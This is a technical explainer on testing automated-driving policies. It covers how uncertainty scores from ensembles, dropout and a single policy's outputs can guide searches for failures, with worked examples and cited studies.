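# Using a driving policy's uncertainty to find where its decisions fail

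## What does it mean for a driving policy to be unsure, and why look for failures there?

A driving policy is the learned function in an automated vehicle that turns what the vehicle observes into a driving decision. Developers train it on recorded human driving, on practice in a simulator, or on both, and then need to find out where it drives badly. A good policy drives well almost all the time, so most tests find no failures. One way to choose better tests is to compute an uncertainty score from the policy, which should be high when a decision is unreliable, and look for failures where the score is high. Calling the policy "unsure" means only that this score is high.

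### What goes in and what comes out

Driving policies differ in the inputs they receive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned driving systems, lists camera images, laser and radar measurements, the vehicle's own motion, maps, route commands and, in some recent systems, instructions in ordinary language.

The output matters more here, because an uncertainty score has to come from either the output or the network that produces it. The simplest output is a single value, such as a steering angle. Some policies instead choose among manoeuvres, usually by giving each one a probability. Others score a set of candidate paths and drive the best one. Still others draw paths from a learned distribution, so two runs on the same scene can produce different plans. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues,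 2025) uses similar categories for the newer models that combine vision with language, and adds one for models that write their decision as text for other software to convert into motion.

When a driver turns left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no signal to stop it, waiting, creeping forward and going can all be reasonable, as Guan and colleagues point out. Suppose half the drivers in the training data waited for an oncoming car and half went ahead of it. A policy that outputs one speed and is trained to keep its average error small will choose a speed somewhere in between, which may put the car in the oncoming lane just as the other car arrives. A policy that outputs probabilities can put half on waiting and half on going, which keeps the split visible.

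Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, built a policy for this turn at a T-junction in the CARLA driving simulator. It received the position, speed and heading of its own car and the cars around it. Ten times a second, it rated a handful of candidate paths and a braking manoeuvre by how well each was likely to work.

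### Failures, scenarios and two kinds of test

A scenario is a test situation made up of the road, the weather, and the other road users, with their starting positions and behavior. A failure is an outcome the tester defines as unacceptable. Zhou and colleagues counted collisions and cars that got stuck, meaning they stood still for about five seconds. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), which trains many simulated cars together, counts collisions, leaving the road, and not finishing the trip.

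European law defines "failure" more narrowly than testers do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines it as a component or system ceasing to behave as intended because of a fault. A car that turns into the path of an oncoming van with every part in working order has failed in the testers' sense but not in the regulation's. The regulation defines a "scenario" as a sequence or combination of situations for assessing safety requirements, which is close to how testers use the word. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves both definitions unchanged.

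How a tester defines failure limits what any search can find. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports on driving agents that met both passable and impassable gaps. One agent, BridgeDrive, had the fourth-highest overall driving score, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving agent, 0.26. Decision accuracy averages how often an agent passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it must. A tester who treated a low driving score as the failure could have missed many of BridgeDrive's wrong decisions.

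In an open-loop test, the tester plays back a recorded drive and compares the policy's output with what the human driver did, so the policy's decisions do not change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the decisions move the car, usually a simulated one, and the next observation depends on them. Guan and colleagues give several reasons why the two tests disagree. A recording contains only the states that the human driver reached, so an open-loop test cannot show whether the policy recovers from its own small errors. The test also counts a safe alternative as an error, and the other cars in the recording do not react to the policy. If the recorded driver waited at the left turn and the policy goes, an open-loop test registers a deviation, but only a closed-loop test shows whether the car gets across. Testers can compute uncertainty scores on recorded drives with little effort, but they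 generally need closed-loop runs to learn which high scores are followed by a collision.

### Why random testing finds so little

Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios drawn at random from ordinary traffic. With failure rate p, the expected number of failures in N independent runs is N × p, so a tester needs 1/p = 100,000 runs to expect one failure. Even with that many runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 runs. Finding ten failures, which is still a small sample for identifying a pattern, takes a million runs on average.

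Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing. It fell once in about 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, they would have had to run more than 300,000 random episodes, more than they had used for training.

Commercial driving software has since posed the same difficulty. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested an automated truck's planner, which selects paths by a hierarchy of rules and then optimises them. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They ran 2,000 random episodes over 26 hours and saw no collisions, but that result is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high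 as 1 in 670 (at the usual 95% confidence). At that pace, 100,000 episodes would take about 55 days. Two directed searches each found collisions within 300 episodes. One of them was adaptive stress testing, which trains a search program to make the tested system fail by controlling the test environment.

Small failure rates still matter on the road. In the accident model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), a policy that can fail in any hazardous state at a rate of 10⁻⁵ has a more than 3% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance is well below 1%. A few thousand random runs would not be enough to distinguish these two policies.

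### Two kinds of uncertainty at the left turn

Suppose now that the oncoming vehicle is a tram and that the training data contain hardly any trams. The policy has had few examples from which to learn how fast trams approach or how slowly they brake. The resulting uncertainty is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from too little relevant training, and more data, here more turns in front of trams, could remove it. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that high epistemic uncertainty marks situations where a driving agent could improve if it meets similar ones again.

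Replace the tram with an ordinary car that slows down as it approaches. Its driver may be giving way, or may be about to turn off. The training data may hold thousands of such cars, and the policy may have learned precisely how often each thing happens, yet that does not settle what this driver will do. This is aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the situation itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. (A sharper camera that picked up the car's indicator might, but that changes what the policy observes.)

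The two kinds combine by a standard rule for variances, which *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) applies to driving decisions:

σ²(total) = σ²(epistemic) + σ²(aleatoric)

Each σ measures the spread in the estimated return, the reward that a decision will eventually lead to. A hypothetical junction with an epistemic part of 0.3 and an aleatoric part of 0.4 has a total of 0.5, which unlimited training would reduce only to 0.4. If a second junction had a total of 0.5 that was all aleatoric, a tester who ranked situations by the total would treat the two junctions alike, even though only the first involves a gap in the training.

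### From a high score to a failure

The reasoning behind the method has three links:

1. Training was thin here, so the score is high.
2. Thin training makes the decision more likely to be wrong.
3. A wrong decision leads to a failure.

A tester sees only the uncertainty score, so they have to infer from a high score that the policy had little training in similar situations. That inference can be wrong, and so can the further inference that little training leads to a bad decision.

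Zhou and colleagues offer some early evidence for the first link. They compared three situations at their T-junction, on which the policy had trained 431 times, 38 times and not at all. Ten networks estimated the value of the same action in each, and the variance among their estimates was 0.005, 0.013 and 0.017. Variance rose as training fell, which is consistent with the link, though three chosen examples cannot establish a rule. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) describes the same tendency, with an exception. Its networks predict what the car will observe next, so a hidden vehicle, such as a motorcycle behind the oncoming van, may cause no disagreement if the visible part of the scene is easy to predict. A high score also doesn't always mean too little training, since the slowing car can raise some scores even where training was sufficient. Guan and colleagues also warn that uncertainty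 estimates can be badly off when conditions differ from those in training, which is where a tester would most like to trust them.

The second link does not hold in Zhou and colleagues' own example. The networks' estimates were still close to the true value in the situation on which the policy had never trained, apparently because what it had learned elsewhere carried over. A policy can also learn the wrong thing from plentiful training. Guan and colleagues note that simulated "expert" drivers often have information that a policy with only cameras lacks. An expert that knows the road behind the van is empty will turn, and a policy that copies thousands of such turns may learn to go when its view is blocked, with little sign of uncertainty.

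The third link, between wrong decisions and failures, does not always hold. The car may turn in front of the tram when it should have waited, and the tram driver may brake in time to prevent a collision. Failures can also happen without a wrong decision. One of the two searches by Warner and colleagues produced nine collisions in 300 episodes, and they classed four as unavoidable because avoiding them would have taken harder braking than the truck was capable of.

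### Whose uncertainty, and at what moment

Testers often build their own statistical model to predict, from a scenario's description, whether the tested system will fail. This model's uncertainty reflects gaps in the testing done so far, whereas the policy's epistemic uncertainty reflects gaps in its training. If a policy has trained on a million left turns in rain and the tester has not yet run one, the tester's model is uncertain about them but the policy may not be. If the policy is uncertain about trams, 500 test runs with trams may let the model predict the failure rate quite precisely, but the policy stays as uncertain as before because it doesn't learn from the tests.

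*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses a model built by the tester. It takes failures in a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator or a related policy, and corrects them with a limited number of results from the system under test. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines. Such models, including failure-probability predictors, take time to build. In *SimFusion* (2026), a method that combines simulations of different accuracy, including the one-time work of building the predictor raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 99 seconds of a rival method. The policy's own uncertainty score needs no earlier test results, which is much of its appeal.

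The same score can also be used while the car is driving or in an offline search before or between deployments. Zhou and colleagues used theirs inside the vehicle, where a conventional planner took over when the networks gave too little support to the learned decision. Such an alarm has to assess the car's current situation within a fraction of a second, and a needless alarm may stop the car in traffic. An offline search can take days to compare scenarios that have never occurred, and a mistaken choice wastes one simulation.

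A monitor that is good at warning of failures may therefore be only moderately good at guiding a search for them. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compared three ways of choosing where to test two driving systems: at random, with the SelfOracle monitor, and with Foresee, a forecaster made for directing tests. The failure rate with Foresee was 129% higher than with random choice and 38% higher than with SelfOracle.

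### The four combinations

A trip can have a high or low uncertainty score, and it can end in failure or safely. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* provides data for roughly estimating how often each of the four combinations occurs. It sorted 113,000 simulated trips into ten equal groups by uncertainty score. In the group with the highest scores, 14.96% of trips failed, compared with 1.01% in the group with the lowest. Each group had about 11,300 trips, which gives the following approximate counts.

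| | Failure | Safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest tenth of scores** | about 1,690 trips: the failures a search is after | about 9,610 trips: false leads |
| **Lowest tenth of scores** | about 110 trips: confident failures | about 11,190 trips: rightly left alone |

A false lead is a situation with a high score in which the policy drives safely. Although the score is clearly informative, false leads outnumber failures in the top group here by more than five to one, and the tester spends a run on each. A confident failure is one that occurs while the score is low. Testers don't spend a run on it, because they don't check situations with low scores. They can catch more failures by lowering the score at which they start looking, but this also produces more false leads, and a search that works down from the highest scores still reaches those 110 trips last.

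## How is disagreement between versions of a policy turned into an uncertainty score?

A single network gives one answer for each situation, and that answer may not show how much training it is based on. The usual solution is to make several versions of the policy, using deep ensembles, bootstrapped training or Monte Carlo dropout, then give them all the same situation and measure how far their answers differ. With any of these methods, the answers compared can be steering angles, sets of probabilities or estimates of how well the drive will turn out, and a high score means something different in each case.

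### Making the versions

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately on the same data. Each training run starts from different random weights and often uses the data in a different order. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) explains that many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and each network ends up at a different one. At test time every network receives the same input, and the tester compares the outputs. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained 138 copies of DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image into a steering angle, and grouped them into ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

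Bootstrapped training varies the data as well. For their left-turn policy, Zhou and colleagues stored with each recorded moment a random list of which of the ten networks would train on it. Each network had an 80% chance of being on the list. When a kind of situation had hundreds of recorded moments, every network therefore trained on about 80% of them, but when it had only one, about two of the ten networks never trained on it.

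Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the network several times on the same input. Each run leaves out different units and so amounts to a slightly different network. The tester then compares the outputs of the runs.

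All of these methods approximate the same ideal Bayesian calculation, which would run the network with every possible setting of its weights, count each answer according to how plausible the training data make that setting, and look at the spread of the answers. Nobody can do this for a large network, so the methods use a handful of versions instead.

### Why the versions agree where data were plentiful

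Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the examples. In the left turn across traffic, the data contains thousands of oncoming cars. A version that misjudged them would make large errors on thousands of examples, and training would correct it, whatever weights it started from. All the versions therefore end up close to the same answer. The data contains hardly any trams, so almost nothing corrects a version that misjudges one. Its answer depends on its random starting weights and on how it happens to extend what it learned from cars, so the answers vary widely between versions.

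Zhou and colleagues made use of this by starting their ten networks with widely spread outputs, which only training would draw together.

Nothing guarantees that the answers scatter where data are missing. Networks of the same design, trained on similar data, may extend what they learned in the same way. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, added a device against this to the ten networks that drove a simulated truck:

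output of version k = f_k + β × p_k

Here f_k is a trained network, and p_k is a network with random weights that never change. Training adjusts f_k until the sum fits the data, so in familiar situations f_k cancels out whatever p_k adds. In unfamiliar situations f_k has not learned to cancel p_k, so the versions disagree because their random networks differ. The factor β sets how much p_k contributes. When Hoel and colleagues made β too small, the versions' outputs were too similar for the score to identify unfamiliar situations. If β is too large, f_k has difficulty compensating for p_k even where data are plentiful.

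### Variance, for a steering angle or a path

When each version outputs a single number, the simplest score is the variance. For K versions with steering commands a₁ to a_K:

mean: ā = (1/K) × Σ a_k

variance: s² = (1/K) × Σ (a_k − ā)²

Suppose steering ranges from −1 to 1. Four versions that output 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 have a variance of 0.0002. If two output −0.3 and two output 0.3, the variance is 0.09, which is 450 times as large. The mean in the second case is 0, or straight ahead. If the versions were steering around opposite sides of an obstacle, following the mean would hit it.

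For a planned path, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* computes a 2 × 2 covariance matrix across the runs for the predicted position at each future moment. The matrix contains the variance in each of the two directions on the ground and the covariance between them. On a straight road, disagreement over when to brake spreads the predicted positions along the lane, and disagreement over whether to change lanes spreads them across it.

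### Entropy and mutual information, for a choice

Other policies give a probability to each possible action. Write p_k(a) for the probability that version k gives to action a. The tester first averages the versions and then computes two entropies:

average decision: p̄(a) = (1/K) × Σ p_k(a)

entropy of the average: H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(a) × ln p̄(a), summed over the actions

average entropy: (1/K) × Σ H(p_k)

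mutual information = entropy of the average − average entropy

The entropy of the versions' averaged prediction is high whenever their combined decision is uncertain, whatever the cause. The average of their individual entropies measures only how undecided each version is by itself. Subtracting this second quantity from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from differences between versions. Information theory calls this difference mutual information, which is how much one would learn about the action, on average, by finding out which version had chosen it. The subtraction follows the same logic as the rule for adding variances, with mutual information as the epistemic part.

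Consider four versions that must choose between braking and continuing in a situation where braking is right.

| Case | Probability of braking in the four versions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| **C** | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure 0.693 is ln 2, the largest entropy that two options allow.

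In case A the versions agree completely that the decision could go either way. A policy that had learned from thousands of slowing cars, half of which gave way, would produce the same result, so the uncertainty appears to be aleatoric. But networks that have barely trained often give nearly equal probabilities too, so a mutual information of zero does not prove that training was sufficient.

Case B has the same entropy of the average, so a tester who computed only that number could not tell the two cases apart. But in Case B every version is certain, and half of them are wrong. The training data did not determine the answer, so the one a developer gets depends on the random start of the training run. A search based on epistemic uncertainty is meant to find this kind of gap, and only the mutual information identifies it.

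Case C is the worst for safety, but it scores zero on every measure because all four versions would drive on. A formula that compares versions can't detect an error they all share, and ten more versions trained in the same way might well share it too.

Most real decisions fall between these extremes. If two versions give braking a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the entropy of the average is still 0.693 and each version's own entropy is 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368.

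*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) compared uncertainty measures for driving networks in a simulator and found mutual information the most promising predictor of crashes. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) applies mutual information to the actions of its simulated cars.

### Sorting continuous controls into bins

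Entropy is calculated from a list of options with a probability for each, but steering is continuous, so its range is first divided into intervals, or bins. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) divides steering from −1 to 1 into 20 bins of width 0.1. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* uses 7 levels of acceleration and 13 of steering, so its policy chooses among 91 combinations and has a maximum entropy of ln 91, or about 4.5.

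These policies output probabilities over the bins directly. A policy that outputs a plain number can be handled by counting. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, run the policy repeatedly on the same moment and sort each run's steering, throttle and brake commands into bins. The share of runs in a bin serves as its probability. They compute an entropy for each control and combine the three in a weighted sum:

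U = w(steering) × H(steering) + w(throttle) × H(throttle) + w(brake) × H(brake), with weights that add up to 1

If five of ten runs fall in one steering bin and five in another, the steering entropy is 0.693. Each run lands in exactly one bin and so has no entropy of its own. The entropy of the average therefore equals the mutual information, and Case A cannot arise. The score's meaning depends on how the runs differ. Do and colleagues allow dropout, an ensemble or small changes to the input. With changed inputs, the score measures how sensitive one network is to its input rather than disagreement between versions.

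Binning also discards the distance between commands. With intervals of a tenth, commands of 0.09 and 0.11 fall into neighbouring bins, so a pair of runs that outputs them has an entropy of 0.693. A pair that outputs −0.9 and 0.9 has the same entropy, although its variance is 0.81 rather than 0.0001. Commands of 0.01 and 0.09 share a bin and count as full agreement. A tester whose policy has continuous controls therefore has good reason to look at the variance alongside the entropy. Computing the entropy of each control separately also loses information about how the controls are combined. If half the runs brake and steer left while the other half accelerate and steer right, the separate entropies are the same as if all four combinations were equally common, although the runs contain two plans in the first case and four in the second.

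### Disagreement about how well the drive will go

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by practicing in a simulator that gives it rewards and penalties. Many such policies include a network that estimates the value of a situation or an action, which is the total reward that will follow, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the 2021 experiment by Hoel and colleagues, the truck received a reward of 10 for crossing a junction and a penalty of 10 for a collision. Versions of a value network can disagree about how much reward will follow, which is different from disagreeing about what to do.

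Suppose one network gives going a value of 9 and waiting a value of 7, while another gives them values of 3 and 1. Their estimates for going have a variance of 9, yet both networks would choose to go. Versions can also agree on the value but choose different actions. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, they may split evenly between the two sides.

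Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of comparison, computing the variance of the ten estimates and the share of networks that rated the learned action above the one proposed by a conventional planner. In the example just given, that share would be 100%, despite the large variance. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* combines the two kinds by adding the standard deviation of the value over five dropout runs to the mutual information of the action. The sum covers more than either part, since it can be high when every run brakes but the runs give different estimates of whether braking will be enough. It also implicitly weights the two parts by their scale. Doubling all the rewards would double the value part and leave the action part unchanged, and with five runs the action part can never exceed ln 5, about 1.6.

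Dividing the standard deviation by the mean is one way to remove the scale of the rewards. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, did this for a truck and trailer on a simulated one-way highway, again with ten networks. In ordinary traffic the ratio for the chosen action settled at about 0.01 after four million training steps, and they set a limit of 0.02. Training included no oncoming traffic and no stationary cars on the highway. The ratio was consistently above 0.2 in various situations with an oncoming vehicle, and it exceeded the limit as soon as a stationary car came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range. Beyond that range the networks had no information about the car, so it could not make them disagree. A drawback of the division is that the ratio becomes very large when the mean is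 close to zero, as it may be where rewards and penalties balance.

A tester also has to decide which actions to include in the score. The 2020 figures are for the action the truck chose. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead averages over the available manoeuvres, which gives a score for the whole situation. That average can be high because of a manoeuvre the policy would never choose, since a trained policy has usually stopped trying bad actions and may have little data on them. The chosen action therefore seems the better guide for finding failures.

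Jin and colleagues train six networks to estimate safety and six to estimate general performance, such as speed and comfort, and compute a variance within each group. They combine the two variances with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but a tester could rank situations by disagreement about safety alone. Their training procedure also penalises each network for straying from its group's average, so some of the agreement within each group comes from the penalty and would be there even with less data.

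### Comparing whole distributions of outcomes

An estimated value is an average over what might happen. A turn that always earns 5 and a turn that earns 10 three times in four and −10 otherwise have the same value. Hoel and colleagues' 2021 method therefore has each network predict a whole distribution of returns, in the form of quantiles. If Z_k(τ) is the return that version k expects to exceed with probability 1 − τ, then:

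aleatoric part = variance over τ of the average of Z_k(τ) across versions

epistemic part = variance over versions of the average of Z_k(τ) across τ

In one example from Hoel and colleagues, a car nears the junction slowly because the car ahead of it has just turned off. A single network of this kind predicted that the slow car would turn off too and rated going as the best action, but its estimated returns included a small chance of a collision and had a variance of 12. This is aleatoric uncertainty, since the network had trained on such traffic. To produce epistemic uncertainty, they raised the top speed of the crossing cars from the 15 metres per second used in training to 25. A fallback that stopped the truck prevented most of the extra collisions when the limit on epistemic uncertainty was strict enough.

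The epistemic part of these formulas compares only the averages of the distributions, so it can miss large differences between versions. Suppose one version predicts returns of 4, 5, 5 and 6 at four quantiles and another predicts −5, 5, 10 and 10. Both average 5, so the variance of the averages is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries two ways of comparing more than the averages.

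The Wasserstein distance averages the absolute differences at each quantile, which gives (9 + 0 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 4.5. With more than two versions, the method averages this distance over all pairs. The method's alternative measure averages only the lowest returns in each version, a quantity called the conditional value at risk in finance, and takes the variance of those averages. Using the lowest quarter of returns, the versions above have averages of 4 and −5, so the variance is 20.25. This difference is important for finding failures because only the second version predicts that the turn may end badly.

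The experiments do not show which formula is better for that purpose, because they used the scores to decide when a policy in training should receive expert advice. The results for that use were mixed. In the densest traffic, when advice came in blocks of five steps, policies trained with the bad-outcome score succeeded in 60.7% of trips, compared with 57.8% for the Wasserstein score. With blocks of ten steps, the figures were 59.3% and 60.6%. Both gaps were smaller than the variation between runs.

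### How the settings change the score

The dropout rate changes the score directly, regardless of the training data. If one unit contributes an amount c to the output, and the usual rescaling keeps its average contribution at c, then a dropout rate of q causes a variance of c² × q / (1 − q). Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.2 increases q / (1 − q) from 0.053 to 0.25, so the variance grows nearly fivefold with the same weights and the same situation. The number of training examples can affect the score only through the weights, which is a weaker connection to the data than an ensemble has. High rates also make the driving worse. Grewal and colleagues tried rates from 0.05 to 0.35, and the lowest worked best. They discarded networks with rates above 0.40, which could not complete a lap.

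More runs or more members mainly make the score less noisy. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, the variance estimated from K versions has a relative standard error of √(2 / (K − 1)), which is about 71% with 5 versions, 47% with 10, 25% with 32 and 13% with 128. Zhou and colleagues used ten networks and found a variance of 0.013 for a situation with little training and 0.017 for one with none. Another ten networks could easily have reversed that order. The difference between 0.005 and 0.017 is more convincing.

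Using few versions also biases the score. The formula given earlier underestimates the true variance by a fifth on average with five versions and by half with two. Mutual information cannot exceed ln K, which is 0.693 for two versions. Scores from ensembles of different sizes, or from different dropout rates, are therefore not comparable, and a tester should rank situations only by scores from the same set-up.

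Adding more versions brings diminishing returns. Grewal and colleagues found that going from 32 to 128 dropout runs did not improve failure prediction, and that five ensemble members did nearly as well as fifty.

A scenario contains many decisions, so the tester must also combine their scores into one. For example, in a 20-second drive with ten decisions a second, five decisions might score 0.6 and the other 195 might score 0.02. The average would be 0.03, close to that of an uneventful drive, while the maximum would be 0.6. Grewal and colleagues took the maximum within short windows of time because averages had looked less promising in earlier work.

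### What it costs

Monte Carlo dropout takes less training time and storage than an ensemble, but it is no faster to run. Grewal and colleagues measured 2.5 milliseconds per image for 5 ensemble members, 17.7 for 50 members, 13.6 for 32 dropout runs and 46.9 for 128. Each evaluation therefore takes between a third and half of a millisecond with either method, so the total time depends on how many evaluations the tester wants. In an offline search, this is short compared with the time a simulator needs to render the scene.

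Training several networks takes longer than training one, but if they train in parallel, the time increases less than in proportion to their number. Hoel and colleagues needed 72 hours to train ten networks in 2020, compared with 36 hours for one. In 2021, the times were 72 and 12 hours, and the ensemble that predicted whole distributions took 96 hours.

Running several full copies of a large modern policy takes a lot of computation. *NTR* (2026), a system that plans a path from camera images, combines just two networks that differ in their random seeds, and this roughly doubles the computation for every decision. (It pools their candidate paths to drive better and does not compute an uncertainty score.) Developers can reduce the computation by letting the versions share most of the network. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous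 Driving*, all versions use one encoder, the part that condenses the camera and laser data, and only the final parts differ. However, if the encoder's output omits a pedestrian, the versions have no information about the pedestrian to disagree over.

A tester who receives a finished policy may be unable to apply any of these methods directly. An ensemble requires the training data and the training procedure. Dropout requires a network that was trained with it. Grewal and colleagues' original DAVE-2 model was unsuitable, so they added dropout layers and retrained it. In such cases, the score measures the uncertainty of similar, newly trained networks, which may be uncertain in different situations from the deployed policy.

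## What can be read from the output of a single policy?

A tester who has only the finished policy and cannot train more copies can still compute uncertainty scores from its output. Which scores are available depends on whether the policy outputs probabilities, action values, scores for candidate paths or a sample of paths. Most uncertainty scores require little computation beyond running the policy. Without a second copy to compare, however, the tester cannot tell directly whether a spread in the output comes from too little training.

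### Entropy and the action margin

If the policy gives each manoeuvre a probability, the tester can take the entropy of those probabilities. The main alternative is the action margin:

margin = probability of the most likely action − probability of the second most likely action

A small margin counts as high uncertainty. The two scores can disagree, as in this made-up left turn:

| | Wait | Creep forward | Go | Entropy | Margin |
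|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| **Situation 2** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.040 | 0.25 |

Situation 2 is more uncertain by entropy, but Situation 1 is more uncertain by margin. The margin measures how close the policy is to switching its decision, and uses only the top two actions. Neither formula accounts for the fact that waiting and creeping are nearly the same, while waiting and going are not.

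*Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) applies both scores to robot policies that output an action as a series of discrete tokens. It adds two more scores, the highest single probability and DeepGini, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. It computes each score for every token and combines the results into one number per step.

### The action-value gap and critical states

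Many policies from reinforcement learning also estimate action values. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used these values to find the situations in which the choice of action matters most:

gap(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) × Σ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of available actions, and both the maximum and the sum run over all of them. The gap is how much worse a random action would be than the best one. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the situation is a "critical state". The gap is small on an empty motorway, where a slight change of speed makes no difference, and large when the car in front brakes hard, because only braking works well then.

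The purpose was to help people decide whether to trust a policy by showing them its critical states. A car has learned something wrong if it treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, or if it doesn't treat a red light as critical. A missing critical state is harder for people to notice. In a study with 72 participants and the video game Pong, trust fell significantly when the policy chose a wrong action in a critical state, but not when a critical state was missing.

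Huang and colleagues also give a version for policies without action values, in which a state is critical if the entropy of the action probabilities is *below* a threshold. This reverses the usual search for high entropy, and it makes sense for their policies because the training method rewarded random behaviour wherever it did no harm. High entropy in such a policy often means that any action will do, so a tester who ranked situations by entropy might start with empty roads. They found the version based on action values more reliable in practice, since a policy can learn to raise its entropy without changing what it does.

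The gap measures how much is at stake in a decision, not uncertainty or danger. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tried using it to guide a search and described two situations where it misleads. The invented values below illustrate both, with an empty road for comparison.

| Situation | Keep speed | Brake | Accelerate | Change left | Change right | Gap |
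|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safely boxed in by traffic** | 9 | 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 12.4 |
| **About to crash whatever it does** | −10 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0.8 |
| **Empty road** | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |

The boxed-in car, with other cars ahead and on both sides, has a large gap because most actions would cause a collision. But it is following at a safe distance and only has to carry on. The car that is about to crash has a small gap because no action helps any more. Its gap equals that of the empty road because the two situations differ only in the overall level of their values, and subtracting the average removes that level. Du and Driggs-Campbell concluded that a measure of danger needs information from outside the policy, and trained a classifier on human judgements instead.

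The last instant before an unavoidable crash is arguably of little use to a tester, because the wrong decision came earlier. The gap may still have been large at that earlier moment, but it depends on the network's own value estimates, so it may be small there too if the network has never learned that going is dangerous.

### Cluster Entropy, for planners that score many paths

Hydra-MDP, a planner from 2024, rates 8,192 candidate paths on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision, and drives the path with the best combined score. Scaling the combined scores to add up to 1 and taking their entropy gives a misleading measure of uncertainty, because many of the paths are near-duplicates with nearly the same score. On a clear, straight road, many almost identical forward paths score well, so the entropy is high even though the decision is not in doubt.

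Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, therefore proposed Cluster Entropy, which works as follows:

1. Draw 100 of the 8,192 paths at random, favouring those that score well on average.
2. Pick five of the 100 to represent sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right. The sharp turns are the paths that end furthest to each side, the slight turns are those closest to half that distance, and forward is the path with the least sideways movement.
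3. Assign each of the 100 paths to the nearest representative.
4. Add up the planner's scores within each group and divide by the total, which gives five shares.
5. Take the entropy of the five shares. It can be at most ln 5, or about 1.61.

In a small example with ten paths, eight go forward, one goes slightly left and one goes slightly right. On a clear road, the forward paths score 0.9 each and the other two score 0. The entropy over the ten paths is ln 8, or 2.08, but the Cluster Entropy is 0 because the forward group has all of the score. With an obstacle in the lane, the forward paths score 0 and the other two score 0.9 each. The entropy over the paths falls to ln 2, or 0.693, and the Cluster Entropy rises to 0.693. Plain entropy ranks the clear road as more uncertain, and Cluster Entropy reverses the order.

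The correction is only partial because the method adds the scores within a group rather than averaging them, so the entropy still depends on how many paths each group contains. If all ten paths scored the same, but six went forward and one went in each of the other four directions, the Cluster Entropy would be 1.23, not the 1.61 that five equally good directions should give. The groups also separate paths by direction but not by speed, so driving straight on and braking in lane can fall into the same group. That is a problem at the left turn across traffic, where the choice that matters is whether to wait or go.

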